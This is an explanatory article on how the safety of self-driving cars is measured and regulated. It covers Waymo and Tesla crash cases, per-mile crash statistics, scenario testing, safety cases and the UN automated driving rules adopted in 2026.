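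### Tesla and poor visibility

Unlike a robotaxi, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in October 2024 after four crashes in which conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. The inquiry initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and its purpose was to determine whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor and respond appropriately.

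Tesla's recordings almost certainly contain plenty of glare and fog, which are common, but they may contain far fewer cases in which glare hides a pedestrian until the last moment. More data may not help if the cameras cannot detect the pedestrian. The car then has to detect that its view is blocked and slow down, or warn the driver in time. These crashes cannot be compared directly with those of robotaxis, because they also involve a driver who did not step in successfully.

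### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car was empty after dropping off a passenger in front of the school and was travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo car, then quickly crossed the road between her vehicle and a large SUV in front of it.

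The car braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the impact carried less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the human driver.

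Waymo's post does not name the model. It is probably NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that its response time is based on human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the danger takes to become clear, and a and b are constants fitted to the human data. The modelled driver therefore responds faster to a child who suddenly appears than to a car that slowly drifts out of its lane. Waymo can make the modelled driver quicker or slower by changing a, much like choosing a better or worse driver from the population. Once the modelled driver responds, the braking force rises at a steady rate to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*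 (2023), a survey of such models.

Waymo's comparison implies that its car started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have, according to a rough calculation that assumes both brake at a constant 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres, while slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. Such a lead is plausible for a computer that monitors the road continuously, but Waymo published neither the calculation behind its comparison nor a margin of error.

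The comparison also assumes that the human would have reached the same place at the same speed. By the same rough figures, a person with those slower reactions could have stopped before reaching the girl if they had been driving at 11 mph. Some people would have driven that slowly past a queue of parents dropping off children, and some might have noticed a car door opening or expected a child to run out. Others would have driven faster than 17 mph or been looking at a phone, and hit her harder than the modelled driver.

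The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency opened an investigation into whether the car was appropriately cautious under those conditions, including whether it obeyed posted speed limits. Waymo's model cannot be used to answer that question, because it starts with the car already travelling at 17 mph when the child appears.

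## What crash rates per mile can show

Comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers hit children requires a crash rate for each, the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. One collision with a child does not show which rate is higher. Crash rates come from real roads, so they avoid the reality gap, but measuring them for rare events takes a great many miles.

### How many miles without a death?

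Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). If a fleet has had none, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit for the rate of an event that has not yet been observed. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, the rule gives 95% confidence that its death rate is below about three per 100 million miles.

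Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to match human drivers. They took the US rate to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

With the 2024 rate of 1.20, the distance falls to about 250 million miles, because human drivers had set an easier standard to meet.

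Both figures assume no deaths. A single death raises the 2.996 to 4.74 and the distance, at the 2024 rate, to 395 million miles. Even a system with half the human death rate would probably fail the test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Showing a modest improvement takes far more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles for an improvement of 20%, but criticises such estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

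Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, but the public was already riding in its cars for most of them. Comparing injury crash rates takes far fewer miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet with none could show a lower rate after about 800,000 miles.

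### Matching the human drivers to the robotaxis

Robotaxis work mostly in dense parts of cities, and often late at night. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is then 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown and has three crashes per million miles is 25% above that rate, but 25% below the rate of four that humans would have on the same mix of streets.

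The newest peer-reviewed comparison makes this correction for both place and time. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, studied 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They built the human benchmark in three steps:

1. They took crashes and mileage from state records for the same counties, on surface streets only.
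2. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drove most.
3. They used hour-by-hour traffic data to give more weight to the times when Waymo drove most.

Human drivers matched in this way crashed between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the average driver. The hours from midnight to 4 a.m. matter a great deal. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that they account for only 1.5% of human mileage, while the share of Waymo's driving done overnight is four times as large.

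The table compares the study's figures with the latest ones on Waymo's site. Both adjust the human benchmark for place and road type but not for time of day.

| Outcome | Reduction over 127 million miles (95% interval) | Reduction over 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% (77–88%) | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% (80–93%) | 82% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% (78–100%) | 95% |

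These rates count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, and an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started from the crash reports that all operators of automated vehicles must send to NHTSA. Because these include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, they read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, they kept 159 (22%) as definite or possible cases.

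Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, although this figure rests on only two crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very uncertain because it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police.

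How much safer Waymo's cars appear than human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas and did not adjust for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo did adjust for them and focused on the streets its cars use most. Waymo's own rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below IIHS's. Waymo's rate is lower even in the second comparison, which is biased against it because its count includes injuries too minor for a police report.

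### What the data show about injuries and deaths

The evidence on injuries is strong because two teams using different methods found large reductions, with uncertainty intervals far from zero. The evidence on serious injuries is thinner but still convincing. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury in 271.3 million miles, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. A rough calculation that accounts only for chance gives a range of 85% to 99% for the true reduction. The count of three may also rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

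Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 over 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of none, so the lack of fatal crashes is very weak evidence that driverless cars have fewer of them.

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them as a separate category. It may be close to having enough. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crash involvements in 271.3 million miles, and an equally safe fleet would have less than a 2% chance of having one or none. This is approximate because fatal risk varies so much by place. Waymo's researchers found that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes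 8.4 times as often as those in Boston.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. The company replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data would make each result less certain. Both points are true, but a bad release could still go unnoticed. Suppose an update tripled the injury-crash rate for two weeks, while the fleet drove four million miles. It would cause five or six extra crashes and raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' yearly figures show Waymo's rate falling from 1.75 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but a yearly rate could also hide two bad weeks.

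The results apply to places where Waymo has already driven many miles. None of its cities in the comparison gets much snow, and both Waymo and IIHS left out motorways. Motorway driving needs its own benchmark, because human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on motorways. Adding motorway miles to the robotaxi total while keeping the surface-street benchmark would make the robotaxis look safer than they are.

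NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to compensate. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment to its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

A better objection is that robotaxis are often empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the share of crashes that injured someone. It was 28% for all driverless cars, 44% for occupied ones and 66% for human-driven cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its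 reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good answer because it shows that the cars also have fewer severe impacts.

Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo, as do the people who report its crashes and mileage. Waymo publishes data that let others repeat the calculations, and NHTSA can act against a company that reports crashes inconsistently. IIHS's analysis is independent but uses Waymo's data. The wording of crash reports can also mislead. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from the reports. Recorded damage locations showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them, so Jang relied on the recorded damage for that question.

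Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its total includes crashes where a careless driver hits a stationary robotaxi. About half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, for which its rate is only 48% lower than human drivers', compared with 96% lower for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Insurance claims come closer to measuring legal responsibility. A study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with human drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. But none of these measures includes every crash a robotaxi might cause. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else, Waymo's comparison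 excludes the crash because nothing touched its car, and police data on human drivers have the same gap.

Waymo's crash rate per mile reflects the safety of the whole service, including its remote assistants, and that overall safety is what matters to a pedestrian. The rate does not show how safe the software would be alone, or whether the rate would stay the same if each assistant had to help more cars.

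The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a system safe. Waymo says it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

### What other operators publish

The same comparison isn't possible for any other company. Teoh and colleagues report that operators other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, and that no national rule requires them to. The 736 crashes in their study included 141 involving Cruise vehicles and 53 involving Zoox vehicles. Without Zoox's mileage, readers can't tell whether 53 crashes is high or low for the distance its vehicles drove.

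Jang's method avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that one struck them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Leaving out Waymo gave a similar ratio of 14 to 100, but the interval ran from 0 to 45. A company could match this pattern and still crash far too often, because the mix of crashes doesn't measure their rate.

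Even identifying driverless crashes is difficult, because companies fill in the federal form differently. For the type of operator, Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selected only "None" for 2021–24 would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, so a study meant to cover the whole industry would be almost entirely about Waymo.

### A low average can hide a dangerous situation

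An overall crash rate adds up many situations:

R = Σ eₖqₖ

where eₖ is how often a car meets situation k per mile, and qₖ is the chance that it crashes when it does. If eₖ is small, qₖ can be very large without much effect on R.

Suppose a robotaxi has an injury crash in one of every 10 encounters with a flooded road, compared with one in 1,000 for human drivers. Suppose also that a car encounters a flooded road once per million miles in a dry city and once per 20,000 miles in a wet one.

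| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except floods | 377 | 57 |
| Floods in the dry city (100 encounters) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Total in the dry city | 377 | 67 |
| Floods in the wet city (5,000 encounters) | 5 | 500 |
| Total in the wet city | 382 | 557 |

In the dry city, the robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though they are 100 times as dangerous on a flooded road. If the company moves the same cars to the wet city, they have 46% more injury crashes than human drivers. The dry city's average was accurate, but it depended on how rarely the cars drove on flooded roads.

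During a storm, dozens of cars with the same software may encounter flooded roads in one afternoon. Their crashes would not be independent, so the usual formulas, which assume independence, would understate the uncertainty in the crash rate. Injury rates also leave out failures that hurt nobody, so Waymo's cars could keep passing stopped school buses while the company's injury record remained excellent.

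Ordinary driving also cannot easily rule out such a weakness. Suppose the cars had met 100 floods in the dry city without a crash. By the rule of three, the company could claim only that the probability of a crash was below 3% per flood, 30 times the human figure of one in 1,000. Showing that the cars match the human figure would take about 3,000 crash-free encounters, or three billion miles of driving. Developers could simulate 3,000 floods much sooner.

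### Why a failed test needs a weight

Scenario-based testing puts a driving system through chosen situations instead of waiting for them to happen. Zhao and colleagues argue that this method lacks a statistical foundation. Developers have no sound rule for when to stop testing, and full coverage of a list of scenarios does not tell them how much risk remains. They propose measuring the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from real driving:

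θ = Σ pᵢθᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of real encounters that belong to scenario type i, and θᵢ is the chance of failure within that type. Suppose a system fails 20% of its tests with a mattress on the road, which happens in one in 10 million encounters. It fails only 0.1% of its tests with a car cutting in, which happens in one in 1,000 encounters. The mattress adds 0.00000002 to θ and the cut-in adds 0.000001, or 50 times as much. Engineers who went by the raw count of failed tests would work on the mattress first. They would also need to consider how much harm each failure does, since θ counts a scratch and a death equally unless they define failure more narrowly.

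Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing a few that appear every five years. Tests that resemble ordinary driving expose the frequent faults without targeting them.

That does not make ordinary driving the better test in every case. Imagine a single fault that appears in 1% of the scenarios of one type, and a developer with a budget of 100,000 tests. Scenario-based testing divides them equally among 1,000 types, giving each type 100 tests. Its chance of finding the fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, however common that type is on the road. Random sampling of real driving gives these results:

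- If the type makes up one encounter in 100,000, random sampling has about a 1% chance of finding the fault.
- If the type makes up one encounter in 10, random sampling is almost certain to find it.

Scenario-based testing is therefore much better at finding the rare fault, but it has a 37% chance of missing the common one, which would cause 10,000 times as many failures. In this example, engineers remove each fault completely and introduce no new ones, which is optimistic for a learned driving model.

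The shares pᵢ are hard to measure, and they change with new roads and roadworks. Importance sampling depends on these same shares. Missing-probability estimates can suggest how much driving the list leaves out, but not how the system would behave in that driving.

A simulator adds its own error to the estimated rate. Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator only if its estimate is probably within a chosen distance of the estimate from real roads. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. The calculated confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. An improved version with 58 near misses (2.9%) passes.

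This check works for near misses because they are common. Crashes are so rare that 500 road scenarios would usually contain none, and a simulator that never produced a crash would appear to agree perfectly with the road data. Two estimates can also match even when completely different failures produced them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers also need other evidence, such as whether the simulator's physics is sound and how carefully engineers built it. They suggest combining that evidence with test results using Bayesian statistics, which start from a stated prior belief and update it as data arrive. How to justify such a belief for a self-driving car is an open problem.

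## Safety cases and the international rules that require them

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lets a developer combine crash rates, scenario tests, simulation and engineering judgement, none of which is enough alone. British nuclear and offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases for decades. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules that require a safety case for automated driving systems (ADS). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the rules as the first global regulations of their kind.

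### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops for school buses". Evidence is anything that helps show whether the claim is true, such as test results. The argument explains why that evidence is enough. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) defines an argument as "a structured description of how the evidence is sufficiently complete and comprehensive". If the evidence is test results, the argument has to explain why those tests were the right ones, because even ten thousand passed tests prove little without that explanation.

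Suppose a company claims that, within its operational design domain (ODD), its cars illegally pass no more than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the company divides it into narrower ones.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What the evidence bears on | A doubt that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests include every common way of meeting a stopped bus | A list of 72 variants, checked against recordings from the fleet and from school buses | Coverage | Bus cameras keep recording encounters that fit none of the variants |
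| The car detects the bus and its signals in each variant | Results on recordings kept out of training, scored separately for each variant | Perception, including of rare variants | The signals are out of view from a side street |
| The car stays stopped until the signals end | Closed-loop simulation of every variant | Driving behaviour | A later software release changes how the car predicts the bus's movements |
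| The simulation gives the same results as the road | Paired runs in simulation and on a test track with a real bus | Simulator accuracy | Simulated buses do not trigger a calculation that makes real cars move off |
| Remote assistants do not cause violations | Trials of how often assistants misjudge a bus's signals | Human error | Assistants make more mistakes when other drivers are passing the bus |
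| The violation rate stays below one in 1,000 in service | Counts of violations and of encounters with stopped buses | Performance after release | The company does not know how many stopped buses its cars have met |

Safety engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater. Some defeaters suggest that the claim itself is false. For example, if the cars illegally passed two buses in their first 100 encounters, the company's claim would be hard to defend, because a true rate of one in 1,000 would produce two or more violations only about 0.5% of the time. Other defeaters undermine the evidence for the claim without suggesting that it is false. If simulated buses behave differently from real ones, a perfect score in simulation is not evidence for the claim, even if the car would also do well on the road.

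The claim about the violation rate also depends on evidence about how often each variant occurs on real roads. Suppose the company simulates 3,000 encounters, split equally among the 72 variants, and sees no violations. By the rule of three, this supports a rate below one in 1,000 for an equal mix of variants. But each variant had only about 42 runs, so the car could still fail about 7% of the time in any one of them. If it failed that often in a variant that makes up a fifth of real encounters, that variant alone would cause about 14 violations per 1,000 encounters.

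Simulator error also limits what a company can show through simulation. If five in every 1,000 simulated passes would have been violations on the road, the real violation rate is at least five in 1,000, however many simulations the company runs. To show by experiment alone that fewer than one in 1,000 passes is false, the company would have to repeat about 3,000 simulated passes on a test track without a single violation. Few companies would stage that many runs for a single claim, so most would also have to argue from how the simulator works, for instance by showing that its simulated buses give the driving software the same inputs as real buses.

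### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL 4600 is one of two voluntary standards that guide developers in writing safety cases. The US standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. It lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must address, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance and remote assistance, but does not set a pass mark for driving or prescribe particular tests. It also includes many prompts about hazards that other developers have overlooked.

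UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, and it links measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims in the safety case. One indicator could be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 stopped school buses. If that number rises above the claimed limit, part of the safety case is wrong, even if no child has been hurt.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, the Cruise robotaxi that pulled over after hitting a pedestrian did what engineers had designed its software to do. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

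| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A bus stops ahead in daylight, and tests show that the car waits behind it | Engineers know that the car cannot see a bus's signals from some side streets |
| Unknown | The car would handle a bus with unusual markings, but nobody has tested this | A software update makes the car move off to clear the way for a stopped bus, and nobody has noticed |

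Developers try to make both hazardous groups smaller. They search for unknown hazards through analysis, testing and driving. Once they find one, they can change the design or narrow the ODD to exclude it, as Waymo did with fast roads that were likely to flood. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard lets them decide what level is acceptable.

A scenario is known only if engineers have identified it, even if the data cover it. Waymo's data almost certainly included school buses, but the software conflict behind its recall was apparently unknown until its cars began passing the buses. Adding data closes a coverage gap only if engineers know what to add, and it does not remove a hazard caused by a rule.

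### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

WP.29, the forum that sets international vehicle standards, adopted the rules in two legal forms with the same technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both cover systems of SAE Level 3 and above, which do all of the driving within their ODD.

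In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on companies' safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which summarises the UN documents.

The safety management system concerns the company rather than the car. It sets out who is responsible for safety, how staff find and reduce risks, and how the company controls suppliers, from development until after the cars are on the road. The law firm Sidley reports in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft called for regular internal and external audits. Such duties target failings like Uber's poor supervision of its operators before the Tempe crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United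 States, objects that rules about internal processes do not guarantee any minimum level of safety on the road. That is true, but the UN rules also require evidence about the car.

This evidence goes into the safety case, in which the manufacturer describes the system and its ODD, explains how the design deals with hazards, and supports its claims with arguments and evidence. The January 2026 draft also required an independent review but, as the Alliance points out, did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company.

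Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Each kind of test can correct weaknesses in the others. A simulator can run all 72 school bus variants in an afternoon, a track can show whether the simulated stops are accurate, and public roads can reveal an approach to a bus that the variants left out. The authority then assesses the safety case and can run its own confirmatory tests.

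Guidance still in preparation explains how an authority might choose these tests. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor would start from the feature, its ODD and the scenarios and claims in the safety case. The tests may take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and some may be virtual. Other proposed guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the authority vary the starting conditions of the manufacturer's tests to check that the results are representative. In a school bus test, for example, the assessor might start the car on a side street instead of the main road.

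The rules continue to apply after release. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three kinds of reporting in the January draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The thresholds included injuries that needed medical attention and damage that required a tow truck. The Alliance considers these too broad, because someone who got a bandage from a pharmacy might count as injured. But passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would meet neither threshold, so an authority would have to learn of it another way, such as from the periodic reports. Consumer Reports also asks for the number of miles driven. For school buses, the equivalent would be the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.

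Cars must also store data that help investigators reconstruct events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 proposal would require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Such a recording would have covered the whole approach in Tempe. In San Francisco, the robotaxi finally stopped 8.8 seconds after it hit the pedestrian, so a recording that ended seven seconds after the impact would have missed the end of the dragging.

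### What manufacturers must show about their simulators

A toolchain is the set of programs and models that together produce a simulation, such as the models of the road, the sensors and the other traffic. Toolchain credibility is evidence that it is accurate enough for the particular claim it supports. In Sidley's summary of the draft, toolchains "must be credible and understood", so that people can rely on the results and know their limits. The duties include the following:

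- The manufacturer documents the scope of each toolchain and identifies its limitations. The proposal of June 2026 put this duty in a new paragraph, 5.2.1.8.1, of the global regulation.
- The manufacturer documents the qualifications of people who work on the simulations. The Alliance describes this requirement in its comments on the January draft.
- The authority assesses whether the test environments are suitable. According to Sidley, it may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

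The EU already had similar requirements in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It divides a simulation's credibility into five questions: what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the operational design domain (ODD) under test.

Documenting a simulator's scope and limits can determine whether a safety claim has any support. Suppose a company has compared its simulator with track tests of a car stopping behind a school bus on dry roads at up to 40 mph, but has never checked how the simulator renders a stop arm against low sun or how simulated drivers behind the car react when it stops. A good scope statement would list both omissions. An assessor could then reject any claim about glare that rests only on those simulations. In Lambertenghi, Flores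 Valdez and Stocco's tests of a small car, a statement that the simulator did not reproduce lidar noise would have warned readers not to trust passing results in simulation.

The Alliance calls the simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive" and wants assessors to judge a simulator's outputs rather than the credentials of the staff. Comparing outputs with real tests is the stronger check where such tests exist, because qualified people can build a bad simulator. But many of the most important scenes, such as a child falling in front of a car at 40 mph, have no real test. For those, an assessor has to rely partly on how the engineers built the simulator and whether they were competent.

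An accurate toolchain can still lack important scenarios. A company might perfectly simulate every school bus scenario on its list, but the list might not include a bus stopped on an undivided road while three cars drive past it. Assessors therefore need to check coverage separately from credibility, even when the company presents both as "simulation evidence".

### What the rules leave without a number

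The draft rules required an automated driving system (ADS) to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but did not define how to measure this. Proposed guidance treats the phrase as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use a model of a human driver, a comparison of behaviour or a combination of methods. According to GlobalAutoRegs, no method counts as better than the others.

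The choice of reference driver can decide the result of the comparison. In the Santa Monica collision, the robotaxi did better than Waymo's modelled driver, who approached at the same speed. A driver who had slowed down for the school traffic might have stopped in time, and a company could describe either driver as competent and careful.

The rules also require the absence of "unreasonable risk" but do not specify how many deaths or injuries per mile would be unreasonable. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need shared notions of safety and risk to communicate and to know what to expect.

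The EU's 2022 regulation is unusual in suggesting a numerical limit, though not a binding one, of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 20 mph, that is one death per 200 million miles, or less than half the US death rate for all driving. Companies and critics can check a fleet's record against this limit, but the fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit.

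The Alliance complains that the draft did not say how many test scenarios were "sufficient" or how to decide whether a situation was "reasonably foreseeable". The draft also did not say how often audits should take place. The guidance may become even less specific. A European Commission proposal on tests of a car's fallback response (what it does when it cannot continue normally) removed references to the number of test users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), manufacturers would instead explain their choice and number of scenarios.

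No single sample size would suit both a slow shuttle and a robotaxi, so it makes sense to leave the number open. Dropping the statistical methods is harder to defend. The rules could require every company to state its claimed failure rate and its confidence in that rate, without dictating either. An assessor would then see that 42 successful runs cannot support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

The regulators who wrote the rules have also found gaps in them. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan's paper proposed examining end-to-end models separately, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises both papers and a list of testing questions that the European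 Commission left for a second phase of work.

In November 2026, seven parties including China, the EU and the United States asked WP.29 to authorise that phase. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), they want intermediate draft amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. The guidance document, which will not be binding, could be adopted sooner, in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

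### From adoption to national law

WP.29's vote did not make the rules law anywhere. Each of the two texts takes its own route.

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the members on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be legally adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. It will then apply to every member except those that have objected or said they will not apply it yet. The six-month period means Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force as soon as UN News reported after the June vote, when it said the rules should do so in about a month. *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準*, a summary by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), also gives January 2027 as the expected date.

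Once the regulation applies, countries that use it recognise one another's approvals, so a carmaker with German approval would not need to repeat the whole process in Japan. But vehicle approval does not determine whether traffic law allows a car to drive without a human, who is liable for a crash, or whether a city will license a robotaxi service.

GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement and does not apply automatically. Each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. If a country decides it cannot, it notifies WP.29 in writing and gives the reason, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A country can therefore vote for the regulation without changing its domestic law.

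### The EU, Britain and China

The EU, Britain and China have adopted their own laws, all of which require more than a manufacturer's word.

| | Main rule | Safety benchmark | Check before release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk, with a suggested limit on deaths per hour | Type approval by a national authority | In force since 2022, with a consolidated text dated 24 March 2026 |
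| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Authorisation by the government | Passed, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | GB 44721-2026 | In the draft, at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver | Safety case assessment and conformity tests | Issued on 30 July 2026, in force from 1 July 2027 |

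The EU's regulation covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and cars that park themselves. It requires safety management, scenario-based testing, credible virtual tools and reports on cars in use, so European manufacturers already know most of the UN approach. The regulation originally applied only to small production runs, but the Commission said in its 2025 action plan for the car industry that it would begin lifting that limit, first for automated parking. Inside Global Tech predicts that the EU will add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon after the UN process is complete. That would also bring in Level 3 cars, which have a driver who takes over on request.

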